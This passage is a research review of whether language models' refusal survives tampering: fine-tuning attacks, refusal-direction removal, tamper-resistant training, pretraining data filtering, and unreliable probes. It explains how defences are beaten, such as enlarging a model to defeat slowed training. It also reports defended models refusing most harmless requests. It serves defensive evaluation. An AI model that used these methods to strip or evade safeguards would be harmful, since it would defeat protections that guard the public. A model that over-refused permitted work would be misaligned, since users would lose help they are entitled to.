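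More broadly, different parameters can compute the same function but respond differently to training. If a model outputs *abx*, then *a* = 1, *b* = 1 gives the same outputs as *a* = 4, *b* = ¼, but a small training update changes the output about eight times as much in the second version. The same information can be read from both versions, so a certificate based on information has to hold for the version that training changes fastest, among those an attacker can reach.

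The order of training can also affect recovery. Suppose a model is a single number that starts at 0. A harmful example has the label +1 or −1 and moves the number halfway towards it, and each safe example moves the number halfway back to 0. If the harmful example comes last, the model ends at 0.5 or −0.5. If three safe examples follow it, the model ends at 0.0625 or −0.0625. The sign matches the label in both cases, so both models contain the same information about it. An attacker who then trains on the harmful example with the same step size needs two updates in the first case and three in the second to reduce the error (half the squared distance from the label) below 0.01.

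Rosati and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a 160-million-parameter language model, which tended to recover a task sooner if it had learned the task later in training. They also measured recovery in a very small version of BERT, on a task where guessing is right half the time.

| Version of the model | Accuracy before recovery | Updates needed to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the task | 91.7% | 0 |
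| Trained on the task, then scrubbed | 53.4% | 252 |
| Never trained on the task | about 50% | 75 |
| Random parameters | 50.0% | more than 1,000 |

The last three versions are all close to chance, but their recovery times differ more than tenfold. The scrubbed model took longer than the one that had never learned the task, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because that model was also worse at the abilities the researchers wanted to keep. In one run, rewriting the scrubbed model's parameters without changing its outputs made recovery more than ten times as fast.

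Removing information can still be useful, as Rosati and colleagues say, because it can slow an attack in particular cases. To certify that it does, a developer would have to limit how much progress any allowed form of training could make, and the limit would have to hold throughout the attack, as the model's features change. Rosati and colleagues' bound instead gives conditions under which recovery must be fast.

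### Slowing the training itself

If the amount of information doesn't determine how quickly a model recovers, a developer could try to control the speed directly. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues examined this idea in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (February 2026), eight months before the paper on information.

If the error rises very steeply in one direction, a large training step overshoots and makes things worse, so the attacker has to take small steps, which slows progress in every other direction. Suppose the error is

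½*Lu*² + ½*v*²,

where *u* and *v* are two parameters and *L* measures the steepness along *u*. With the standard step size of 1/*L*, each update multiplies *v* by 1 − 1/*L*. When *L* is 1, a single update brings *v* to zero. Reducing *v* to a tenth of its starting value takes 230 updates when *L* is 100, and about 23,000 when *L* is 10,000. Cleverer methods that also rely only on slopes do better, but even for the best of them the guaranteed number of steps grows with the square root of *L*.

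Rosati and colleagues considered two other ways to slow training and found them unpromising. One is to trap the model at a point where every small change to its parameters increases the error, but such points are rare in large networks and hard to find. The other is to move the parameters far from any harmful solution, which is difficult because a pretrained model is already close to solutions for most tasks.

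The paper's own method, SpecDef, increases the steepness. It greatly enlarges some of the values in a few layers and adds layers that cancel the effect, so the model behaves as before. Scores on standard benchmarks changed by at most about one point. When SpecDef was set high enough, fine-tuning broke the models, including one with 20 billion parameters, before they became useful for the harmful task. But SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons people want open-weight models.

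The paper then proves a limit on this whole approach. The proof assumes that the inputs are bounded, and that the network's nonlinear parts don't amplify their inputs much and have similarly limited derivatives. Under these assumptions, the only way a developer can make the error arbitrarily steep without changing the model's behaviour is to change the layers' weight matrices. If *M* is the largest factor by which any layer can stretch its input, an attacker who understands the defence can reduce it to the *k*-th root of *M* by making the model about *k* times larger.

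That favours the attacker. If *M* is a million, a model three times as large (*k* = 3) brings the factor down to 100. If the developer multiplies *M* by a million, the attacker only has to raise *k* to 6 to get the same result.

Rosati and colleagues therefore separate safety from security. By safety they mean protection when nobody is attacking, such as when a company accidentally weakens refusal while adapting a model to its own documents. Slowing training could help there, especially if future versions can slow only harmful training. Security means protection against people trying to defeat the safeguard, and the theorem shows that slowing training can't guarantee this against attackers with enough skill and money. The theorem doesn't cover attackers who can afford to train a new model from scratch or to train one to imitate the protected model.

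They suggest that future work look to established computer security instead:

- hardware attestation, in which a device proves what it is and what it is running;
- functional encryption, in which a key lets its holder compute one approved function of encrypted data and nothing else;
- model compilation, which would distribute a model in a form that is harder to alter.

These routes would reduce the openness they are meant to protect. Casper and colleagues point out that a model locked to particular hardware isn't open-weight in the usual sense, because users can't run it independently. They also consider a related technique, homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, but current tools for it can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters.

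### Never teaching the dangerous knowledge

A developer can also accept that refusal may not last and try to make its loss less dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models without biology text that could help someone make a weapon. A model that never learned this material would be less useful to an attacker, even if it answered every question.

They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. To build the filter, they had another language model extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. The stronger filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The weaker filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it removed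 only the flagged documents that a classifier judged risky, which were 4.96% of the documents in that stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The tests used harmless questions about related biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall noticeably.

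O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of relevant biology papers, over about 10,000 updates. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid the main alternative defence, did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

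The filtered models could still answer questions well when a user supplied a passage that contained the answer. Adding the alternative defence, which scrambles a model's representations of harmful text, prevented this in the released models. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

### How durable the ignorance is

The figure of 10,000 updates holds for the attacks O'Brien and colleagues tried, and they acknowledge that other attacks might work better. In their February tests, Rosati and colleagues found that fine-tuning could restore the tested knowledge to the strongly filtered model in far fewer updates.

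The October paper tests how much of the resistance, if any, comes from the missing knowledge. Rosati and colleagues rewrote the unfiltered model's parameters so that it behaved the same but trained more slowly. They then trained it and the original models on biology questions for 293 updates.

| Model | Updates to reach 60% on the training questions | Final accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
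| Unfiltered | 125 | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten | 225 | 42.7% |
| Strongly filtered | 150 | 45.3% |

The rewritten model had learned from all the biology text, yet it looked slightly more resistant than the filtered one. A rewrite in the other direction let the filtered model learn the training questions about as quickly as the unfiltered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may do little or nothing to make models harder to retrain.

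That goes further than the evidence. The experiment used three runs per model and less than 3% as many updates as the longest test in *Deep Ignorance*. It also compared a sped-up filtered model with an unfiltered model as released. By the paper's reasoning, each model should be judged by its fastest version, and the unfiltered model might become faster too. The experiment does show that a difference in recovery time doesn't by itself prove that missing knowledge caused it.

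A newer method is meant to add to the resistance during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary updates, they used some of the removed documents for one update that worsened the model's predictions on medical text. The table shows how much medical text each model then needed to match the unfiltered model's predictions on such text.

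| Parameters | Filtering only | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.47 million tokens | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens | 20.4 |

By contrast, a standard method of suppressing knowledge after training never raised the requirement above 1.5 times that of filtering alone. The timing seems to matter, since Rosati and colleagues had dismissed this kind of reversed training as ineffective on a finished model. The growing ratio is encouraging, but 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the text used to pretrain the largest model. The attacks also used the models as released, so they don't show what rewriting the parameters would do.

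### Why filtering does not protect refusal

Refusal is a behavioural tendency, and filtering training data seems to work much less well for tendencies than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune for harmful behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data.

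O'Brien and colleagues suggest an explanation. Detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, so removing those documents can keep a model from learning it. Complying with a request requires no such precise facts, and a model can pick up the habit from almost any text in which someone gives a helpful answer. They present this as speculation, but Casper and colleagues see the same pattern across several studies. Filtering appears to last when it covers a whole field of science, and not when it targets toxicity, refusal or a narrow scientific topic. (The two papers share several authors, including O'Brien and Casper, so this is not an independent judgement.)

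Filtering pretraining data may make refusal worse. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier findings that models can be harder to teach to refuse correctly in an area when they saw less undesirable content from it in pretraining. A model may need some familiarity with a harmful subject to recognise requests about it. A developer who wants a model to know little about a harmful subject and also refuse requests about it may therefore have to trade one against the other.

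### How current risk assessments judge tamper-resistant training

Tamper-resistant training aims to make a model's safeguards survive later changes to the model. In their 2026 review, Casper and colleagues are pessimistic about the versions that developers apply after pretraining. Papers that introduce a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. When other researchers try to break the same defences, the longest that Casper and colleagues know of one lasting is several hundred updates. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

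They suggest running such methods for longer or during pretraining, as Glarou and Jaggi have since done, and training against a wider variety of attacks. But they say it isn't clear whether any amount of resistance would create a meaningful barrier, because even thousands of fine-tuning updates may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. The framework quotes the judgement of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that tamper-resistant training is promising but has so far been hard to make robust. It advises developers to attach wider uncertainty to risk estimates for open-weight models than for models they keep on their own servers, because nobody can say how long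 the safeguards will last. For models of intermediate risk, it recommends giving access to vetted users first, or releasing the model in stages, instead of relying on safeguards in the parameters.

Tse and colleagues are more confident about filtering because nobody can reactivate a capability that a model never learned. But someone can still teach the model that capability. The one-parameter model had never learned its task either, and it needed only one update because everything else the task required was already in place. Similarly, a model that knows a lot of ordinary biology may need less training to learn the dangerous parts than its test scores suggest.

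### What an attacker has to supply

An attacker needs a source of the missing knowledge to restore it, and O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The harmless biology documents in their tests came from a project whose datasets and test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. Truly dangerous material could be harder to collect because it takes more expertise. An attacker can instead give the model relevant documents each time they use it, but someone who can find those documents may not need the model much.

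An attacker can retrain a model to stop refusing without supplying material on chemistry, biology or programming. The model learned these subjects in pretraining, and refusal only kept it from using them for certain requests. The attacker only has to change how the model responds to harmful requests.

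## Which tests can show that refusal is gone or protected

A failed attack is little evidence that a defence will withstand other attacks. On a small Llama model, the INSEP defence kept the harm score to 0.146 under the worst attack that removes refusal directions, compared with 0.832 for the undefended model. But when Brugere and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model briefly on harmful examples, the scores were 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without it. The other six defences they tested also scored within 0.07 of the undefended model after fine-tuning.

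A failed probe is just as hard to interpret, because the information may be gone or the probe may be too weak to find it. Averaging over different kinds of request can also hide information. A probe may also measure something that merely correlates with harm. In behavioural tests, a model can look safe because it is too damaged to answer anything.

### A weak reader can look like success

While developing Obliviator, Akbari and colleagues tried a simpler version that did all the erasure in one step. Neural networks trained to recover the erased attribute then did no better than chance. But a support vector machine, a kernel classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups, was about 80% accurate on the same representations.

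The successful classifier used a narrow kernel, so it classified each new example mostly by the labels of the nearest training examples. If erasure had arranged women's and men's biographies like the black and white squares of a chessboard, this method could do well with a few training examples from each square. A neural network would have to learn the whole pattern, which it might never do in training.

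Akbari and colleagues then compressed the representations into fewer numbers and trained the networks again, and the networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The original representations had contained the information, but in a form that made training difficult. In the 2018 experiments on tweets, a fresh network of the same design was enough to expose the leak. Here, it took a different kind of classifier or a change to the input.

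Tests of INSEP also gave different results with different readers. Brugere and colleagues used five readers to separate harmful from harmless requests in the small Llama model. The table gives the chance that each reader scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Reader | Undefended model | INSEP, three training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the averages | 1.000 | 0.53–0.59 |
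| Best linear reader | 1.000 | 0.997–1.000 |
| Kernel classifier | 1.000 | 0.95–0.97 |
| Kernel classifier after whitening | 1.000 | 0.997–1.000 |
| Length of the representation | 0.506 | 0.51–0.54 |

Someone who used only the difference between the averages might conclude that the model no longer represented harmfulness. The last probe also can't show that the defence removed this information, because its accuracy was already close to chance on the undefended model.

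An accurate probe doesn't necessarily identify the best direction to remove. In the undefended model, removing the best linear probe's direction raised harm from 0.08 to 0.40. Removing the difference between the averages raised it to 0.54, although that direction separated the requests slightly less well. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how vulnerable refusal is.

Attacks differ as much as readers do. Brugere and colleagues tested defences including latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's representations during training so that it learns to behave safely anyway. With this defence, average harm across eight models was 0.003 under the weakest attack and 0.506 under the strongest. They found that earlier papers on defences against removing the refusal direction had each tested at most one such attack. With so few attacks, the choice of attack can determine which defence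 appears best.

### An overall test can hide subgroups

Even a good probe can miss information about the protected attribute if it is tested on all the data pooled together. In November 2026, He and colleagues proved that linear erasure cannot avoid this problem whenever the protected attribute is associated with the task and a linear model can still use the representation for that task.

The main example is a hospital that shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, because a tube reveals past treatment. In the data, 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

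Consider a linear score for the diagnosis that reveals nothing extra about tubes. Among images with the same diagnosis, the average score must then be the same with and without a tube. Call this average *a*₁ for a collapsed lung and *a*₀ otherwise. The overall averages are

with a tube: *a*₀ + 0.88(*a*₁ − *a*₀)

without a tube: *a*₀ + 0.11(*a*₁ − *a*₀).

They differ by 0.77(*a*₁ − *a*₀). Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero, so *a*₁ = *a*₀ and the score is useless for the diagnosis. If the hospital wants a useful score, it has to accept either an overall difference or a difference within at least one diagnosis.

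He and colleagues proved a similar result for full independence, which covers readers of every kind. They also give an example in which the two labels are unrelated. Suppose half the patients have a tube, half have a collapsed lung, and neither makes the other more likely. A representation that records only whether the two labels match reveals nothing about the tube by itself, but anyone who also knows the diagnosis can work out with certainty whether the patient has a tube.

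They proposed task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) as an alternative to LEACE, the exact method of linear erasure. It uses the same formula but removes only the difference between the groups within each diagnosis, which takes at most two directions. It is designed to keep the overall difference that follows from the diagnosis. The table gives scores for 19,237 X-rays on the same scale as before.

| What the reader tries to detect | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
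|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the representation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Collapsed lung, linear reader | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The second row shows that LEACE left information about treatment beyond what the diagnosis gives. An auditor who looked only at the first row could miss this, because LEACE's score there, 0.804, is lower than the 0.886 from predicting the tube with the diagnosis alone. The first row also makes TC-LEACE look worse than LEACE, although the two leaked about equally within a diagnosis and TC-LEACE did much less damage to the linear reader.

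However, much of the remaining leakage was nonlinear, which neither method is designed to stop. When He and colleagues limited the attacker to a linear reader, the score within a diagnosis was 0.606 after LEACE and 0.624 after TC-LEACE.

The paper also tested 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, in photographs of celebrities. In four image models, LEACE left 92% to 97% of the original leakage among images with the same task label. Overall tests with nonlinear readers detected this leakage, scoring on average about 0.003 higher than tests within a task label. Most of the pairs were only weakly associated, and the difference grew with the strength of the association. The advantage of TC-LEACE also appeared mainly in strongly associated pairs, and across all 85 it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. An overall test is therefore most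 misleading when the attribute and the task are strongly associated.

He and colleagues did not study refusal, but the same algebra applies if harmfulness takes the place of the tube and topic takes the place of the diagnosis. This application is an inference from their proof. Suppose a model receives equal numbers of requests about drugs and about cooking, and one number in its representation takes these values:

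| Topic | Request | Share of topic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Harmful | 80% | 0.4 |
| Drugs | Harmless | 20% | 1.0 |
| Cooking | Harmful | 20% | −0.6 |
| Cooking | Harmless | 80% | 0 |

Harmful and harmless requests both average 0.2 on this number, so it is linearly guarded. Yet within each topic, a threshold identifies every harmful request. A later layer that also detected the topic could apply the threshold for that topic and refuse correctly.

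If an overall probe fails, an attacker could therefore be wrong to assume that refusal is gone from every topic, and a defender could be wrong to assume that it is hidden. Someone could still look for a direction using only requests about drugs. Harmfulness and topic are probably associated in real requests, as toxicity and topic were in Simai and colleagues' data.

### A probe can pick up a correlated feature

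A probe trained to detect gender may also rely partly on profession. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the representation contains a separate feature that predicts gender perfectly. It happens because training rewards a wide margin, the distance between a classifier's boundary and the nearest example, as well as correct answers.

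In the following example, the first number represents gender and the second represents profession. The last column shows the result of one round of iterative nullspace projection.

| Person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Woman, surgeon | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Man, surgeon | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Man, nurse | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The sign of the first number identifies everyone's gender with a margin of 1, and the sign of the sum of the two numbers does so with a margin of about 1.41. A probe trained for the widest margin will therefore use profession too, even though that doesn't make it more accurate.

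Projection removes the probe's direction, but it also gives one nurse and one surgeon identical representations. A classifier that had identified nurses from the second number alone, without using gender, now receives a number that depends on both gender and occupation. Gender also remains partly readable, because the woman surgeon and the man nurse still have different first numbers.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the task features predict the attribute for the examples closest to the boundary, the first round of projection damages the task features, and later rounds can't repair them. After enough rounds, the method can reduce the whole representation to zero.

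Their second theorem concerns adversarial training. Under similar assumptions, an encoder that still uses gender can have a wider margin on the main task than one that doesn't, while the adversary is equally accurate against both. With a further assumption, training favors the encoder that uses gender. The adversary's accuracy therefore can't show which of the two encoders training produced.

The proofs assume a fixed representation with neatly separated features, so Kumar and colleagues also tested ordinary networks. They started with classifiers that did not use the unwanted attribute, so a good removal method should have left them unchanged. When the attribute and the task were correlated, nullspace projection eventually reduced a classifier that detected contradictions between sentences to random guessing, and accuracy on two tweet classification tasks fell below 60%.

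Stopping early did not solve the problem. When the classifier's accuracy began to drop on an artificial task with a correlation of 80%, it already relied on the unwanted attribute more than it had at the start. Amnesic probing treats a loss of accuracy after removal as evidence that the model was using the attribute. These findings also weaken that reasoning, because these classifiers lost accuracy even though they hadn't used the attribute.

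Kumar and colleagues' theorems don't apply directly to the usual refusal direction, which comes from subtracting averages rather than training a probe. In the four-person example, subtraction finds the right direction, because the women average (2, 0) and the men (−2, 0). But if most of the women were nurses and most of the men surgeons, the averages would differ in the second number too. Similarly, if harmful and harmless requests differ in wording or topic, those differences become part of the direction labeled "refusal".

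The differences in wording can be large. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful requests in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on requests from the training collections but detected only 0% to 43% of the harmful requests in two other collections. A simple classifier based on short word sequences, with no access to the models' representations, did almost as well as the probes on the training collections.

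Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content but kept the phrasing, for example by changing a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes classified 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as harmful. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, the probes classified 83% to 100% as harmless. The probes had evidently learned to recognise a style of request along with, or instead of, its harmfulness.

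Other evidence suggests that probes can detect more than wording. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) used requests in which alarming words appeared in both harmful and harmless examples. Probes scored 0.88 to 0.93 at telling the two apart, while the best text-only classifier scored 0.73. On a separate collection, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of toxic requests, but also 29% to 42% of harmless ones that sounded dangerous.

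Joad and colleagues tested whether directions for different kinds of refusal reflect only the topics of the prompts. They rewrote the prompts used to derive a direction so that each kept its topic but invited another kind of refusal. Adding the direction derived from the rewritten prompts changed the reasons that Gemma 2 gave for refusing. The researchers concluded that the directions mainly track the reason for a refusal rather than its topic. This experiment didn't test whether the directions also contain information about phrasing.

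If removing a direction stops a model from refusing, the direction matters to refusal. But it may also encode other things, so it is a mistake to assume that removing it removes only refusal. Losing those other things could explain some of the damage to the model. A defender can make a similar mistake by hiding a difference in phrasing and assuming that this also hides refusal.

### A broken model can look safe

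A hiring program that gives every applicant the same answer has no gap between women and men, but it is useless for choosing whom to hire. Some fairness methods come close to this. When Akbari and colleagues applied FaRM and KRaM to GPT-2's representations of the biographies, accuracy at predicting professions fell almost to chance. Measuring only the remaining gender leakage would not have revealed this loss.

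Harm scores have the same weakness, because a refusal, an evasive answer and gibberish all count as harmless. On six of their eight models, Brugere and colleagues found defences that reached lower harm than INSEP, but in every case the defence had degraded the model. The table shows three examples. Representation rerouting trains a model to push its representations of harmful text away from their usual values.

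| Defence | Model | Harm | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training | Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.003 | Refused 86% of harmless requests |
| Random aliases | Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.007 | Answered only 17% of questions directly |
| Representation rerouting | Mistral (7B) | 0.011 | Only 62% of responses were coherent |

The composite score guards against this because one of its factors is the worst of three measures of response quality, so good results on two measures can't make up for a failure on the third. A model that politely refuses everything might write coherent sentences, but its over-refusal rate would be 100%, which would make its composite score zero. The first model in the table scored 0.087, well below the undefended version's 0.376.

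The score also depends on how the benchmark combines attacks. Mean harm over five attacks shows how much a defence helps in general, while maximum harm shows what an attacker could do by choosing the best attack. The average composite score for latent adversarial training fell from 0.517 to 0.215 when Brugere and colleagues switched from mean to maximum harm.

Multiplying the measures assumes a particular trade-off between harm and usefulness. A model that causes no harm but answers half its questions gets the same score as one that answers everything well and has a harm score of 0.5. On Qwen 2.5, the random aliases greatly reduced harm but scored lower than no defence, because the model answered so few questions directly. A developer concerned about catastrophic misuse might still prefer the defended model, so the separate measures are worth reporting too.

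It can be hard to tell whether a response is a refusal. Brugere and colleagues classified responses to 500 harmful requests in two ways, by searching for standard refusal phrases and by using a language model as a judge. For a defence called ART, the two methods disagreed on 180 responses. Of these, 163 were non-answers that the phrase search counted as compliance, such as claiming not to understand the request while offering to help. None of the 163 led to a harmful answer when the researchers followed up, so these replies seem to reflect a damaged model rather than one about to comply.

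The language model made more serious mistakes on INSEP's responses. When the researchers checked 54 disagreements by hand, they found 37 harmful answers that the model had marked as refusals, including instructions for stealing a neighbour's Christmas decorations. Brugere and colleagues used a separate classifier for their harm scores, so these errors did not directly lower those scores.

### A test protocol for defenders

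These failures suggest a general procedure for testing a defence before release:

1. Use several kinds of reader that played no part in training the defence, and test them on new requests. Confirm first that each one works on the undefended model. If a neural network finds nothing, compress the representations and train it again.
2. Repeat the tests within each topic, with enough harmful and harmless requests on each. Report the topics separately, since a good average can hide one where refusal is easy to find or has stopped working.
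3. Include pairs of requests that share a topic and phrasing but differ in whether they are harmful. Also include harmless requests that sound alarming, to check whether a probe is responding to harm or only to the wording.
4. Measure knowledge and behaviour separately. One set of tests should establish whether the model can still recognise harm and answer ordinary questions, and another whether it refuses harmful requests. Neither result can stand in for the other.
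5. Use attacks that the defence was not trained against, including ones that adapt to the defended model and ones that retrain it. Repeat both the training and the attacks, because results can vary widely between runs, and report the worst result along with the average.
6. Check whether responses are coherent, whether they answer the question and how often the model refuses harmless requests. Have people read a sample, especially where automatic judges disagree.

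Kumar and colleagues' test with classifiers that don't use the unwanted attribute suggests one more check. A developer could also train a copy of the model in the same way, but without the part of the training that targets refusal. Damage that appears in both models probably comes from the extra training rather than from hiding refusal.

One successful attack disproves a claim that refusal can't be removed, just as one successful reader disproves a claim that nobody can detect harmfulness. If every attack fails, the developer can report which attacks they tried, on which topics and with how much effort, but can't conclude that no attack would work.
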